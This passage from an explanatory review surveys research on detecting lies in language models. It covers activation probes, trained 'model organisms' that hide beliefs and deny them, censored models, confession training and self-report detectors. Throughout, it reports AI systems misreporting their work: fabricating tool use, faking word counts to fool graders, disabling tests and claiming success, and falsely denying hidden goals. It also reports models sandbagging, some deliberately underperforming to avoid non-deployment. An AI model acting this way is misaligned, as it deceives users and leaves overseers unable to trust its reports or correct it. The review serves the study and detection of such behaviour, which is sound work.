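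These probes also worked on some falsehoods that the conversation doesn't reveal. In one test, models developed in China answered 90 politically sensitive questions, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. The probes separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. They also distinguished a trained model's false denial of a hidden goal from another model's true denial in the same words.

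Another test used multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten. The experimenters then added a hint pointing to a different answer. When the model switched to that answer, they asked whether it would have given it without the hint. If the model falsely said yes, the larger probes detected the false claim almost perfectly on most of the models. This doesn't show that the switched answer was itself a lie, because a hint from an answer key is also evidence and may have changed what the model believed.

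The probes can apparently also detect some deception before it happens. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a model tasks it couldn't complete, for example because a tool was broken, and did not instruct it to deceive. Their detector used activations recorded before the model either admitted the failure or began to fabricate a result, and predicted which it would do with an AUROC of about 0.9.

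### Honest mistakes as the control group

In nearly all of these tests, the honest replies are also correct. The tests compare the Chinese models' falsehoods with truthful answers, and the fabricated results with accurate reports of failure. A probe that detected only falsehood could therefore pass many of them without detecting lies. Cooney and colleagues' prompted lies and von Klinski and colleagues' dataset are both limited to questions that the model can answer correctly. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) warns that most papers on the subject don't distinguish lying from hallucination.

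Very few experiments compare lies with honest mistakes. The most direct comparison is in *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026). Nyoma trained one copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to answer questions correctly, but wrongly when the word "TRIGGER" came first. Another copy, the control, learned only the wrong answers. Both gave the same false replies, but only the copy with the trigger had also learned the true ones. This control is new, as far as Nyoma knows.

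Instead of fitting a direction, Nyoma measured how complex the activations were. The measure, called residual rank, is the share of their structure that the eight strongest patterns leave out:

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) ÷ (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …)

Each σ is the strength of one pattern, and the values are ordered from strongest to weakest. In the smaller version of GPT-2, the average was 0.165 for the lies, 0.077 for the other copy's wrong answers and 0.076 for honest answers. Nyoma interprets the higher average for lies as a sign of conflict between the statement and what the model knows.

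A simpler possible explanation is that the word "TRIGGER" raised the residual rank by itself. Only the lies followed that word, and the two groups of replies without it had almost the same residual rank. To test this, the experiment would need a further control, such as a model that sees the trigger and still answers correctly.

Nyoma also compared lies with ordinary hallucinations in larger models. On Phi-3-mini, every lie had a higher residual rank than every hallucination, with averages of 0.300 and 0.198. But Nyoma produced the lies with a role-play instruction to treat a fact as wrong within a story. Residual rank rises with prompt length, and Nyoma's check for this compared lies only with honest answers, on a different model. The smallest model tested, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, had a higher residual rank when it hallucinated than when it answered correctly, so part of the signal in that model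 may be uncertainty.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, compares wrong answers to questions that a model knows with wrong answers to questions that it doesn't. The method borrows from a police technique in which a suspect sees the true detail of a crime among invented ones, and examiners look for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto gives a model a multiple-choice question and records its activations at the end of each option. The direction w is the average difference between correct options and incorrect ones, taken from questions that the model answers correctly. The suspicion score is:

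D = (highest w·h among the options) − (w·h of the option the model chose)

D is large when the model seems to recognise one option but chooses another. It should be small when the model chooses the option it finds most familiar, even if that option is wrong.

On three versions of Gemma 2 9B altered to withhold answers, D separated the two groups of wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.72, 0.85 and 0.89. A method that used only the models' outputs reached 0.65, 0.86 and 0.85. Dingeto combined the two methods on the second and third models and got 0.90 and 0.93, better than either alone, so the activations added information that the outputs-only method missed.

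This is the best available evidence that activations can distinguish a wrong answer given in ignorance from one given despite knowledge. However, the ignorant answers came from the same altered models, so they aren't quite ordinary mistakes. D also measures whether a model recognises the right option, not why it chose another. A model that knows the answer but gets an oddly worded question wrong would presumably score high, as a lying model would.

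## Models trained to say what they do not believe

Most lies in tests of probes come from models that researchers have instructed or pressured to lie. Developers worry more about a capable model that picks up a hidden aim during training and lies to protect it without being told to. Nobody has a confirmed example of such a model to test detectors on, so researchers train "model organisms", which are models deliberately made to hide something. Because the researchers chose what the model hides, they can check whether a detector finds it.

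Researchers who train a model to say something false know what they trained it to say, but not what it believes. Cooney and colleagues imagine a model trained to claim that the sky is green. That model might be lying, sincere or acting by reflex. A lie detector that doesn't flag the claim has missed a lie only if the model still believes that the sky is blue.

### Training can produce a sincere false belief

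Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, training a separate copy of the model on 40,000 generated documents for each claim. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They tested whether the copy trained on this claim relied on it by asking the copy to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

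Models trained this way often applied the false claims in such tasks. They also maintained most of the plausible claims when the experimenters told them that their training had included something false and asked what they actually believed. They were more likely to abandon claims that contradicted basic knowledge. One model, trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

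A model trained to call the sky green might likewise believe it in some conversations but not others. Researchers usually train such models on sample conversations, which may change beliefs less than thousands of documents do, but they still can't assume that the old belief survived.

### Seven families of earlier organisms

Cooney, Africa and Irving, at the UK AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of model organisms with downloadable weights. They looked for evidence that each model held the belief it was supposedly hiding.

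| Family | What the model does | Evidence of the hidden belief |
|---|---|---|
| Password Lock | Imitates a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password | None sought |
| Sandbagging Auditing Games | Does the same, with extra behaviours added as distractions | None sought |
| AuditBench | Shows one of 14 hidden behaviours and denies it | None sought |
| Taboo | Gives hints about a secret word but never says it | The hints identify the word, which never appears in the training text |
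| Secret Side Constraint | Follows an encoded instruction but denies that it can decode it | It follows instructions whose decoded text is not in the training data |
| Soft-Trigger | Gets questions wrong when the prompt contains certain phrases | It reacts to related phrases that are not in the training data |
| Gender Secret | Treats the user as a man or a woman but denies knowing which | It adapts its answers to that gender on new tasks |

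Cooney and colleagues conclude that none of this evidence is good enough to support confident claims about lying. The researchers who built the Sandbagging Auditing Games models wrote that the models probably don't think of themselves as sandbagging. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) kept the secret word out of the Taboo model's training data so that the model had to infer the word. But the model may have learned which hints to give without representing the word itself.

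Gender Secret has the best evidence, but it did only moderately well on new tasks that Cooney and colleagues devised. A model that Cywiński and colleagues trained to treat the user as a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. A later model that Kretschmar and colleagues trained to treat the user as a man assumed the user was a man 49% of the time.

Many of these organisms are built on Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself. Before any such training, it falsely confessed on 4 of 22 yes-or-no questions, for instance to having a hidden objective. Another copy had learned to exploit flaws in the systems that score answers during training. It denied being trained to do so, but claimed to have a secret objective to take over the world. An organism that denies its hidden behaviour may therefore be ignorant of it.

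### Thirteen organisms with visible beliefs

To get better evidence, Cooney and colleagues trained seven new types of organism on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. One type fabricates citations when asked about AI safety, and another deliberately gets maths questions wrong when they are in English. Six of the types worked on both models and one worked on only one of them, which makes 13 organisms.

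For each type, the researchers wrote a system prompt that described the hidden behaviour and told the model to deny it. They gave the prompt to the unmodified model, collected its reasoning and answers on about 2,000 questions, and had GPT-5.5 make small corrections. Then they removed the system prompt from the transcripts and trained the model on them, so that it would behave the same way without instructions.

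One of the resulting models treats every user as a woman. When asked to translate into French a sentence about going to the bakery and being pleased with the trip, it reasoned that the user was female and used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When the user asked whether it believed they were male or female, it reasoned that it knew the user was female but should deny it, then answered that it had no information about the user's gender. This answer is a misreport even if the user is a man, because it contradicts what the model's reasoning treats as true.

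The researchers discarded any reply whose reasoning didn't clearly show the hidden belief. But they had also trained the models on reasoning text, so the models might have learned to write "the user is female" without believing it. To check, the researchers tested the gender and maths organisms on new kinds of task. The gender organisms built on Qwen 3.5 assumed the intended gender in 60% of cases, and those built on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. A model that fully held the belief could still score below 100%, because many of the gender tasks can be answered well without assuming a gender. On 94% of new questions, including puzzles that disguised the maths in a story, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming.

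This is good evidence that the models use the hidden information beyond their training examples. It is much weaker evidence of strategic deception, because most of the model organisms deny their behaviour as a matter of "policy". The exception is an organism that steers users away from recipes and hobbies that harm animals. Its strategic reason to mislead came from the experimenters, whose system prompt told it to reason that users would leave if they found out, which would reduce its influence on animal welfare.

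### Four detectors on prompted and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors. The first is the Goldowsky-Dill probe with its threshold set correctly. The second is a new probe, Did-You-Lie, which reads a model's activations while the model answers the question "did you lie in the last message?" The third, based on a 2023 method by Pacchiardi and colleagues, follows a reply with 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and checks for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The fourth is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's reasoning and reply but not its system prompt.

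For comparison, they also told 31 unmodified models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to answer trivia questions either honestly or falsely. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The table shows median balanced accuracy, except for the judge's results on prompted lies.

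| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Chain-of-thought judge | 0.95 and 0.97 on the two Qwen models | 0.82 |

Apart from the Did-You-Lie probe, the detectors that don't read the reasoning did little better than guessing on the organisms. Poor thresholds explain part of this. The Goldowsky-Dill probe still had an AUROC of 0.75, so it tended to rank lies above honest replies, but the threshold chosen on ordinary text separated them poorly.

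The drop might come from the training or from the kind of lie. To find out which, the researchers gave an unmodified Qwen 3.5 27B the original instructions about the user's gender. The Goldowsky-Dill and unrelated-questions detectors again scored about 0.50, so they can't detect this kind of lie even when the model is prompted to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its decline on the gender organisms.

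The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, also depends heavily on having reasoning to read. It scored 0.53 on prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B and 0.52 on those by Gemma 2 9B, neither of which writes out reasoning before answering. The judge could surely tell that many of these trivia answers were wrong, but it was instructed not to count a factual error as a lie, and without the reasoning it had little evidence that the errors were deliberate.

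A judge model can get much higher scores if it treats errors as lies. *Aletheia retrospective*, by the research group EleutherAI, describes a July 2026 contest to detect lies, many of them told by models trained to lie. EleutherAI had a small judge model answer each question itself and then check the suspect's reply. The judge was told to call the reply deceptive if it confidently stated even one falsehood. This method reached a mean AUROC of 0.926, while the standard probes were often near chance. But the contest's practice data consisted mostly of plain factual falsehoods, such as the claim that Somalia is a type of pasta, and a judge following the same instructions would also flag a sincere mistake.

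EleutherAI also found that a judge can seem to detect lies even when the reply contains no evidence. It collected 60 questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired each with the same denial of knowledge. Three judges separated the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Checking whether a small Qwen model could answer the question did better, at about 0.82, because different models tend to answer the same questions correctly. This overlap may also partly explain the success of Al Zami and colleagues' knowledge direction on a similar task.

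### Proving the belief is already lie detection

Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers need a way to detect a lie before they can label one. This circularity affects their own results, because they kept replies whose reasoning revealed the model's belief and then tested a judge that reads the reasoning. They acknowledge that this selection partly explains the judge's score of 0.82.

The test is fairer to the other three detectors, which don't read the reasoning, but it may still be too easy. A belief that a model spells out in its reasoning may also be easier to find in its activations. Cooney and colleagues say it is an open question whether lies that one method can verify are generally easier for other methods to detect.

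Builders could look for the model's belief in other ways, but each has problems. They can write the start of the model's answer and let it continue, but any opening that contains part of the answer may give the model the belief they are looking for. They can examine the model's activations, but they need a reliable way to identify beliefs there. Or they can infer the belief from the model's training, for example by assuming that it still knows a famous fact, but this assumes that later training didn't change the belief.

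Training a model to pass a test of belief makes the test less informative. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small Qwen model to believe any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt. After training on 10,000 false claims, the model acted on new claims without mentioning that they came from the prompt for 86% of simple questions, up from 9%.

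The researchers then rewarded the model for doing this, which raised its scores on several tests. They warn that the higher scores are harder to trust, because the model may only have learned not to mention the prompt. They also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in a readout of its activations, and found little sign that it represented the claims as false. But it dropped its claims when challenged more often than models trained on documents about a single claim did.

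Labels are also unreliable when the lies are prompted. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 replies and first labelled them by whether the model's answer changed under pressure. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with fuller information, about 25% changed. Some of the supposed lies were probably random variation. A hint about the user's opinion sometimes moved a model's answer towards that opinion and sometimes away from it. The original labels counted every move towards it as a lie, even though the model may only have been unsure.

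### Models trained to censor

Some models in public use give false answers despite having the knowledge to correct them. Chinese developers train their models to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues studied two of these models, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 VL 8B, in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026). When asked how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur traditions, Qwen3 32B replied that the government had always protected and promoted those traditions. At other times, it gave truthful answers about the Uyghurs.

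MASK would not work well on these models, because it relies on honest answers to neutral questions, and their training leads them to answer even those falsely.

Casademunt and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 censored topics. They kept the 100 that Qwen3 32B answered least accurately and used 90 of them for the main test. They scored a refusal as halfway between a true and a false answer, so the selection favoured questions the model answered falsely over ones it refused. As a reference for correct answers, they collected more than 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't censor these topics, and had another model check them.

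They then tried to get the censored models to state these facts. They counted a fact as recovered if, over ten attempts at a question, the model stated it more often than contradicted it.

| What the researchers did | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 VL 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the question normally | 68.8% | 26.5% |
| Added an instruction to be truthful | 76.1% | 26.9% |
| Wrote the opening words of the answer | 77.4% | 36.7% |
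| Put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt | 85.9% | 49.7% |
| Had the model continue a plain document instead of a chat | 85.1% | 60.9% |
| Trained the model on honest answers about unrelated subjects | 77.3% | 73.2% |

None of these methods gave the models information about the censored topics, so the additional facts must have come from what they already knew. The plain-document method gives the weakest evidence of what a model believes. The document showed a "censored Chinese AI" avoiding the question, then had the model write the reply of an "Unbiased AI". A model could do this by imagining what such a character would say, without accepting it as true.

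The plain-document method and the 16 unrelated answers also worked on much larger models. Casademunt and colleagues scored replies from 0 to 100 on what they call honesty, although the scale measures accuracy and completeness. DeepSeek-R1's average rose from 15 to 83 with the plain document and to 77 with the unrelated answers.

Some of the methods seem to work by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty. Filling the prompt with random chat unrelated to truthfulness also made Qwen3 32B more accurate. Training it on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, did too, but training it on a version whose answers DeepSeek had rewritten did not. A habit tied to the usual chat format would explain the effect of random chat more easily than a plan to mislead would. But the experimenters didn't vary what a false answer would achieve, so they can't rule out a plan.

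Ignorance may explain some of the remaining errors, especially in the smaller model, which contradicted 20% of the facts more often than it stated them even after training on honest answers. Casademunt and colleagues say its lower scores could reflect either stronger censorship or weaker ability.

### Recognising their own false answers

Casademunt and colleagues also asked the censored models to assess their own answers. They presented each answer either as another model's work or as the model's own previous reply. They left out answers that were hard to classify as truthful or untruthful. These are the balanced accuracies, with GPT-4.1 mini's assessments for comparison:

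| Who assessed the answer | Answers by Qwen3 32B | Answers by Qwen3 VL 8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The same model, told that another model wrote it | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The same model, asked about its own last reply | 75.3% | 34.4% |

The smaller model flagged 95.5% of its untruthful answers when they were attributed to another model. When asked about its own last reply, it reported a problem with only 20.5% of the untruthful answers, but with 51.6% of the truthful ones. Ignorance can't easily explain the drop from 95.5% to 20.5%, because the model assessed the same answers both times.

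However, the questions were about whether an answer was inaccurate or biased, not whether the model had lied. Someone who noticed a sincere mistake on rereading it would also call it inaccurate. The results therefore show that the models could usually recognise these falsehoods when rereading them, but not that they recognised them while writing.

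## Asking the model whether it lied

Casademunt and colleagues asked the censored models whether their answers were inaccurate or biased. A tester could also ask a model whether it lied. Only a model that knowingly wrote a false figure has a lie to admit. Suppose a model has given the 2020 US poverty rate as 4.8%, and the tester asks two follow-up questions.

| Why the model wrote 4.8% | Honest answer to "Did you lie?" | Honest answer to "Is that figure right?" |
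|---|---|---|
| It believes the figure | No | Yes |
| It bluffed | No, but I was guessing | I don't know |
| It slipped on an oddly worded question | No | No, it was 11.4% |
| It knowingly misreported | Yes | No, it was 11.4% |

A model that keeps up a lie will deny lying, just like a model that believes its answer. How much a denial tells us therefore depends on how often the model admits its lies. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3.5 never admitted lying when asked "Did you just lie?", so a denial from that model is not evidence of honesty.

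Admissions can mislead too. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to misconduct on 17% to 27% of the questions in Cooney and colleagues' three sets. A model may also go along with an accusation. *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are* observes that models caught overselling their work act embarrassed and then do it again, whereas a person would typically get defensive or try to cover it up.

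### Unrelated questions

Since GPT-3.5 did not admit to lying, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote 48 yes-or-no questions about other things, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. Some had no right answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. They asked each question separately, straight after the suspected lie. They then trained a simple classifier to recognize which patterns of answers tend to follow lies.

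The classifier was trained only on cases where GPT-3.5 had followed an instruction to lie or to be honest. It also worked moderately well (AUROC 0.76) on role-plays that gave the model a reason to lie without telling it to, such as selling a phone with a short battery life.

When the experimenters replaced a truthful model's correct answers with wrong ones, the classifier still gave lying a low probability, which suggests that it doesn't just detect falsehoods. But those inserted errors are a poor substitute for honest mistakes, because the model could give the right answers. The classifier's score closely tracked how likely the model was to lie in its next replies, and it could flag a model that had been told to lie but had not yet said anything false. It seems to detect a tendency to go on lying, so it may miss a model that lies once and then answers normally. On the models that Cooney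 and colleagues trained to lie, the method did no better than guessing. In the July 2026 contest that EleutherAI entered, a version of it had a mean AUROC of only 0.567.

### Rewarding honest confessions

Another approach removes the model's reason to deny lying. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a second output, called a confession, after its answer. A system message instructs the model to list every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have followed, say whether the answer followed each one, and note any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

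During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. That score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, which depends on correctness, style, safety and other qualities. A model that cheated on a task can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another by admitting it.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the counts were wrong, and then said in its confession that it had not met the requirement. OpenAI describes the labels as a trick to fool the grader. In the published excerpt of its reasoning, the model says only that exact counting is hard and that it should approximate, which fits a bluff at least as well.

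OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all replies, including those with nothing to confess. If the model misbehaved in half of its replies, it concealed or overlooked about 9% of its misbehaviour, but if it misbehaved in only a tenth of them, the share would be 44%. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a news report on the research, says that the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 of 12 evaluations. It also gives combined results for five evaluations of hallucination:

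| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These figures add up to only 95.3%, so anything calculated from them is approximate. They imply that the model reported about 93% of its hallucinations, but also reported hallucinating in about 21% of the replies where it hadn't. They also imply that more than a fifth of its reports of hallucination were false.

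### Why some confessions failed

OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confession training can't do much about sincere errors. A model that believes the poverty rate was 4.8% will give that figure and then report in its confession that it answered accurately.

The high rate of admitted hallucinations seems to conflict with this, since a model can't admit an error it is unaware of. Many of these hallucinations may have been bluffs, with the confession giving the model a place to report its doubt. The model may also have noticed some errors only when it reread its answer. The false confessions suggest that it was sometimes too ready to doubt itself. An admission that an answer was wrong therefore doesn't show that the model knew this when it wrote the answer.

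It is also hard to be sure that the missed confessions were honest mistakes. OpenAI's researchers examined them and judged that they were, but a model that was skilfully hiding something might look confused too.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect models to confess honestly even to a grader they could fool. Suppose a programming task is so hard that a real solution has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. Suppose also that falsely denying the trick in the confession would work half the time. Admitting the trick is then the better choice if the grader accepts true admissions more than half the time, which is likely because the model can point to the evidence.

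OpenAI tested this idea by training a model on the word-count task, using a grader that was bad at counting to score both its answers and its confessions. During training, the model got better at fooling the grader about its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its failures.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions from before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, the biggest change was that it more often stated clearly that it had failed an objective, instead of saying it was unsure. This looks more like better checking than a shift from lying to honesty.

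In one test, by contrast, the model's confessions fell short more often after training. The model had read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. Its confessions fell short mostly because it admitted submitting wrong answers without saying that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but the missing reason would distinguish strategic deception from other wrong answers.

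A commenter on Barak and colleagues' post argued that the incentive to confess fails when misconduct is subtle. Suppose the grader has a 0.1% chance of noticing that a model tampered with a measurement, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it down. The model then gets a higher average reward by confessing to something trivial instead. One of the researchers replied that they were exploring ways to give the grader more computation than the model, and were heavily penalising confessions that leave out tampering. These measures increase the expected penalty for hiding misconduct, but they only work if the grader can sometimes find what the model hid.

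### Training on supplied falsehoods

Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, used a simpler kind of training to get models to reveal hidden objectives. In each training conversation, the model first answers a factual question, and half of these answers are wrong. The user then asks whether it lied, and the model learns to answer truthfully. Testers later questioned the trained models about hidden objectives. The F1 score, which falls with both missed objectives and false alarms, was 0.98 out of 1. The untrained model lied under the same questioning and scored 0.

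This training also teaches the model to give wrong answers. Chaurasia, Tan and Li, in *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, tested GPT-4.1 on factual questions that it normally answers correctly. It got 9% of them wrong before the training and 48% after. To avoid this, they replaced the supplied wrong answers with ones GPT-4.1 had produced itself. This reduced the error rate to 11%, but the model became much less likely to confess in other situations. In one test, the prompt told the model to defend an answer and conceal any mistake. The model trained on supplied answers confessed 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. For the model trained on its own mistakes, the difference was 5 points.

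Chaurasia and colleagues then showed both models wrong answers and asked if each was correct. Each model rejected 89% of the wrong answers that it would never have given. The model trained on supplied falsehoods rejected only 27% of its own wrong answers, and the other model rejected 47%. Models, like people, are apparently worse at recognising errors they are inclined to make.

The strength of the model's belief in its own mistakes probably doesn't explain why training on them works badly. Chaurasia and colleagues compared training on wrong answers that GPT-4.1 gave often with training on ones it gave rarely, and the results were nearly identical. Training a model to confess to sincere mistakes also teaches it to confuse mistakes with lies, because the truthful answer to "Did you lie?" in those cases is "No, I was mistaken".

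### Twelve kinds of supposed lie

Hopkins and colleagues tested how well models can identify their own lies. They collected the roughly 200,000 replies mentioned earlier from eight families of models in 12 settings. Ren and colleagues' benchmark MASK supplied some of the scenarios. In another setting, the system prompt tells a chess-playing model that its developers will delete it if its rating goes above 1200, and the model then has to choose between two moves. In a third, worked examples teach the model that the starred option is always correct. The model picks a wrong option because it has a star, then justifies the choice without mentioning the star.

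Roughly 25% of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them. Most of the changes involved sycophancy, which is agreement with a user's mistaken opinion, and a variant that tests whether a model judges a message differently when told that it wrote the message. In that variant, 46% of the labels changed. GPT-5's labels are also uncertain. A human annotator checked ten examples of most kinds of lie, and GPT-5 agreed with the annotator on all ten for sycophancy, eight for factual lies, and six for lies told in games. The researchers write that they find it difficult to trust even their best labels.

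The review instructions may have added to the problem. They say that honest mistakes are not lies, but their list of kinds of lie begins with any statement that is "factually incorrect or untrue". A reviewer who followed the list literally would count a sincere mistake as a lie.

Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models to read a conversation and answer "Did you lie?" with a single letter. They trained the models on half the kinds of lie and tested them on all of them. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds used in training. On the other kinds it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than a model without this training, and further training didn't help.

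A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with no special training by answering simple questions about whether a reply was a lie. Smaller models did little better than guessing. So the ability to spot these lies seems to increase with general capability, at least in the models tested. However, some of the lies were easy to detect. In a debate setting, the system prompt told the model to lie, so a detector that could read the prompt didn't need to work out what the model believed.

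### Asking about "the assistant" instead

Hopkins and colleagues found that models of every size did better when asked whether the AI in a transcript had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" They suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character, and that a question about someone else lets it step outside the role. Models sometimes stood by their lies when questioned directly.

The prompts differed in other ways, though. The basic version of "Did you lie?" allowed only the letter A or B, while the version about the AI in the transcript let the model explain its reasoning and give a score from 1 to 100. Reasoning first could improve the judgement in either version, and a 100-point scale can rank replies more finely. A second pair of prompts let the model reason in both versions, but still asked for a letter in one and a score in the other. The experiment therefore can't show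 how much of the advantage comes from asking about "the AI" instead of "you".

Other results suggest that, for some models at least, it does matter whether the model is told that the answers are its own. One of the censored Qwen models flagged its own false answers far more often when the experimenters attributed them to another model. EleutherAI found that Qwen 3.5 27B was a good judge of its own conversations when told that they were another model's, but this did not work for the Gemma and Nemotron models. In that contest, the standard method of having a model evaluate its own reply had a mean AUROC of 0.513, barely better than guessing, while the standard outside judge reached 0.758. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* reports better results for a different set of lies, which models classified with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.88 when asked separately about their own lies.

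Asking a model to judge its own reply as if someone else had written it tests the model's knowledge. If the model corrects the reply's figure of 4.8% to the true rate of 11.4%, it probably had the right figure when it wrote the reply. That is evidence against ignorance, but telling a lie from a slip requires further evidence, such as a system prompt that gives the model a reason to mislead.

### Why the trained detectors did not generalise

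Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why their detectors failed on new kinds of lie. The most important for self-reports is that a model may have no access to the causes of its own answer. In the setting with the stars, one process may choose the starred option, and another may then write an explanation from the content of the question. If the second process gets no information from the first, the model is making up a plausible reason for a choice it can't explain, rather than hiding the star's influence. Training it to answer "Yes, I lied" would then require it to report a cause it has no access to.

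This would help explain why questions about "the assistant" work better, since a reader can notice the star in the transcript without introspecting. But the researchers didn't examine the models' internal processes, so the explanation is untested. Barak and colleagues have reason to hope for more from confessions, because a model that confesses in the same conversation can draw on the activations it computed while writing the answer, including reasoning it never put into words. They haven't yet tested whether this makes confessions more accurate. In their early comparison, mostly about the influence of things like hints, a monitor that read the confession often did worse than one that read the chain of thought.

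The second explanation is that some of the supposed lies were not meant to mislead anyone. A model with low confidence may switch to the user's answer because of how the user worded the question. The many changed labels for sycophancy fit this explanation. A detector trained on such cases could learn to recognise agreement with the user rather than dishonesty, and still score well on examples similar to its training data.

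The third is that the prompt may have changed what the model believed. A model playing a company spokesperson may accept the company's account of a product recall while in that role. The labels would then be wrong, and the detector would learn to recognise the change of role. This could explain why detectors trained on factual lies failed on role-play.

In all three cases, a detector can do well on familiar lies by learning what they look like. The successes support this, since detectors trained on false denials of one ability also worked on deliberately weak chess play, another case of pretending to be unable to do something.

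A model's lack of access to the causes of its answers can't be the full explanation, however. A model can admit a lie about the poverty rate without knowing why it wrote 4.8%, as long as it can detect that it has the figure 11.4%. Introspection matters more for determining whether the model wrote the false figure to mislead someone, and a model that can't tell why it gave an answer could be honestly wrong about that too.

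## False statements by deployed systems

In April 2025, the research group Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's model o3 that had no tool for running code. The model claimed to have run code anyway. In one conversation, it gave the user a supposedly prime number and said it had checked the number with a Python program. The number wasn't prime. When the user pointed this out, o3 said it had miscopied the number from a terminal window, which it didn't have. In another conversation, it said it had done a calculation on a laptop.

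Nobody had told o3 to lie, trained it to hide anything or decided in advance which of its statements would count as lies. Classifying one of its false statements as a mistake, a bluff or a lie requires judging which explanation best fits the record.

### Why o3 claimed to have run code

o3's false claims to have run code may have been a habit learned in training. OpenAI had trained the model to solve problems with a code tool, and its training text includes many posts by people who had run their code, so "I checked this in Python" was often true in those settings.

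Another possible explanation is that o3 couldn't see its reasoning from earlier turns, because OpenAI's software had removed it. When a user asked how o3 had found an answer, the model may have had to guess. This would explain false accounts of earlier turns, but not a false claim about work the model had supposedly just done.

Halstead and Westover describe how training could reward models for false claims about how they reached an answer. Suppose a user requests a particular method, but the model reaches an answer by a shortcut and must reply soon. It can start again, admit to the shortcut, or claim to have used the requested method. A grader that sees only the answer can't tell that the claim is false, so if all else is equal, it will give the claim the highest score. But a wrong answer would probably lose fewer points if the model admitted its uncertainty, so the false claim raises the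 expected score only when the answer is likely enough to be right.

OpenAI found that on questions about people, o3 made more claims overall than its predecessor o1, so it gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Willison (2025) quotes this finding from o3's system card, the safety report that a developer releases with a new model.

None of these explanations requires an intent to deceive, but the record can't rule one out, because OpenAI hides o3's full reasoning from users. The record also doesn't show whether the claims were misreports, which depends on whether o3 represented that it had no code tool. Asking o3 neutrally, in the same set-up, whether it could run code would help answer that.

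In *o3 Is a Lying Liar* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused the model of lying, although he also wrote that he loved it. One commenter argued that "hallucination" had always covered both cases where a model seems to believe what it says and cases where it knows that its answer isn't what people want but gives it anyway. Another replied that a model can describe the right approach when asked and still fail to use it while working. On that view, o3 might have known in principle that it couldn't run code, without this knowledge being active when it claimed otherwise, and only examining its internal states could show whether it was. A defender of the word "lying" answered that models sometimes plan a deception in their visible reasoning, and that behaviour indistinguishable from lying is what people should worry about.

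Users still disagree about whether to call models' false statements dishonest. In the comments on *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil*, one user complains that models disable tests and then pretend to have solved the problem. Another often doesn't see models' false statements as lies, and tries to ask questions that the models can answer truthfully.

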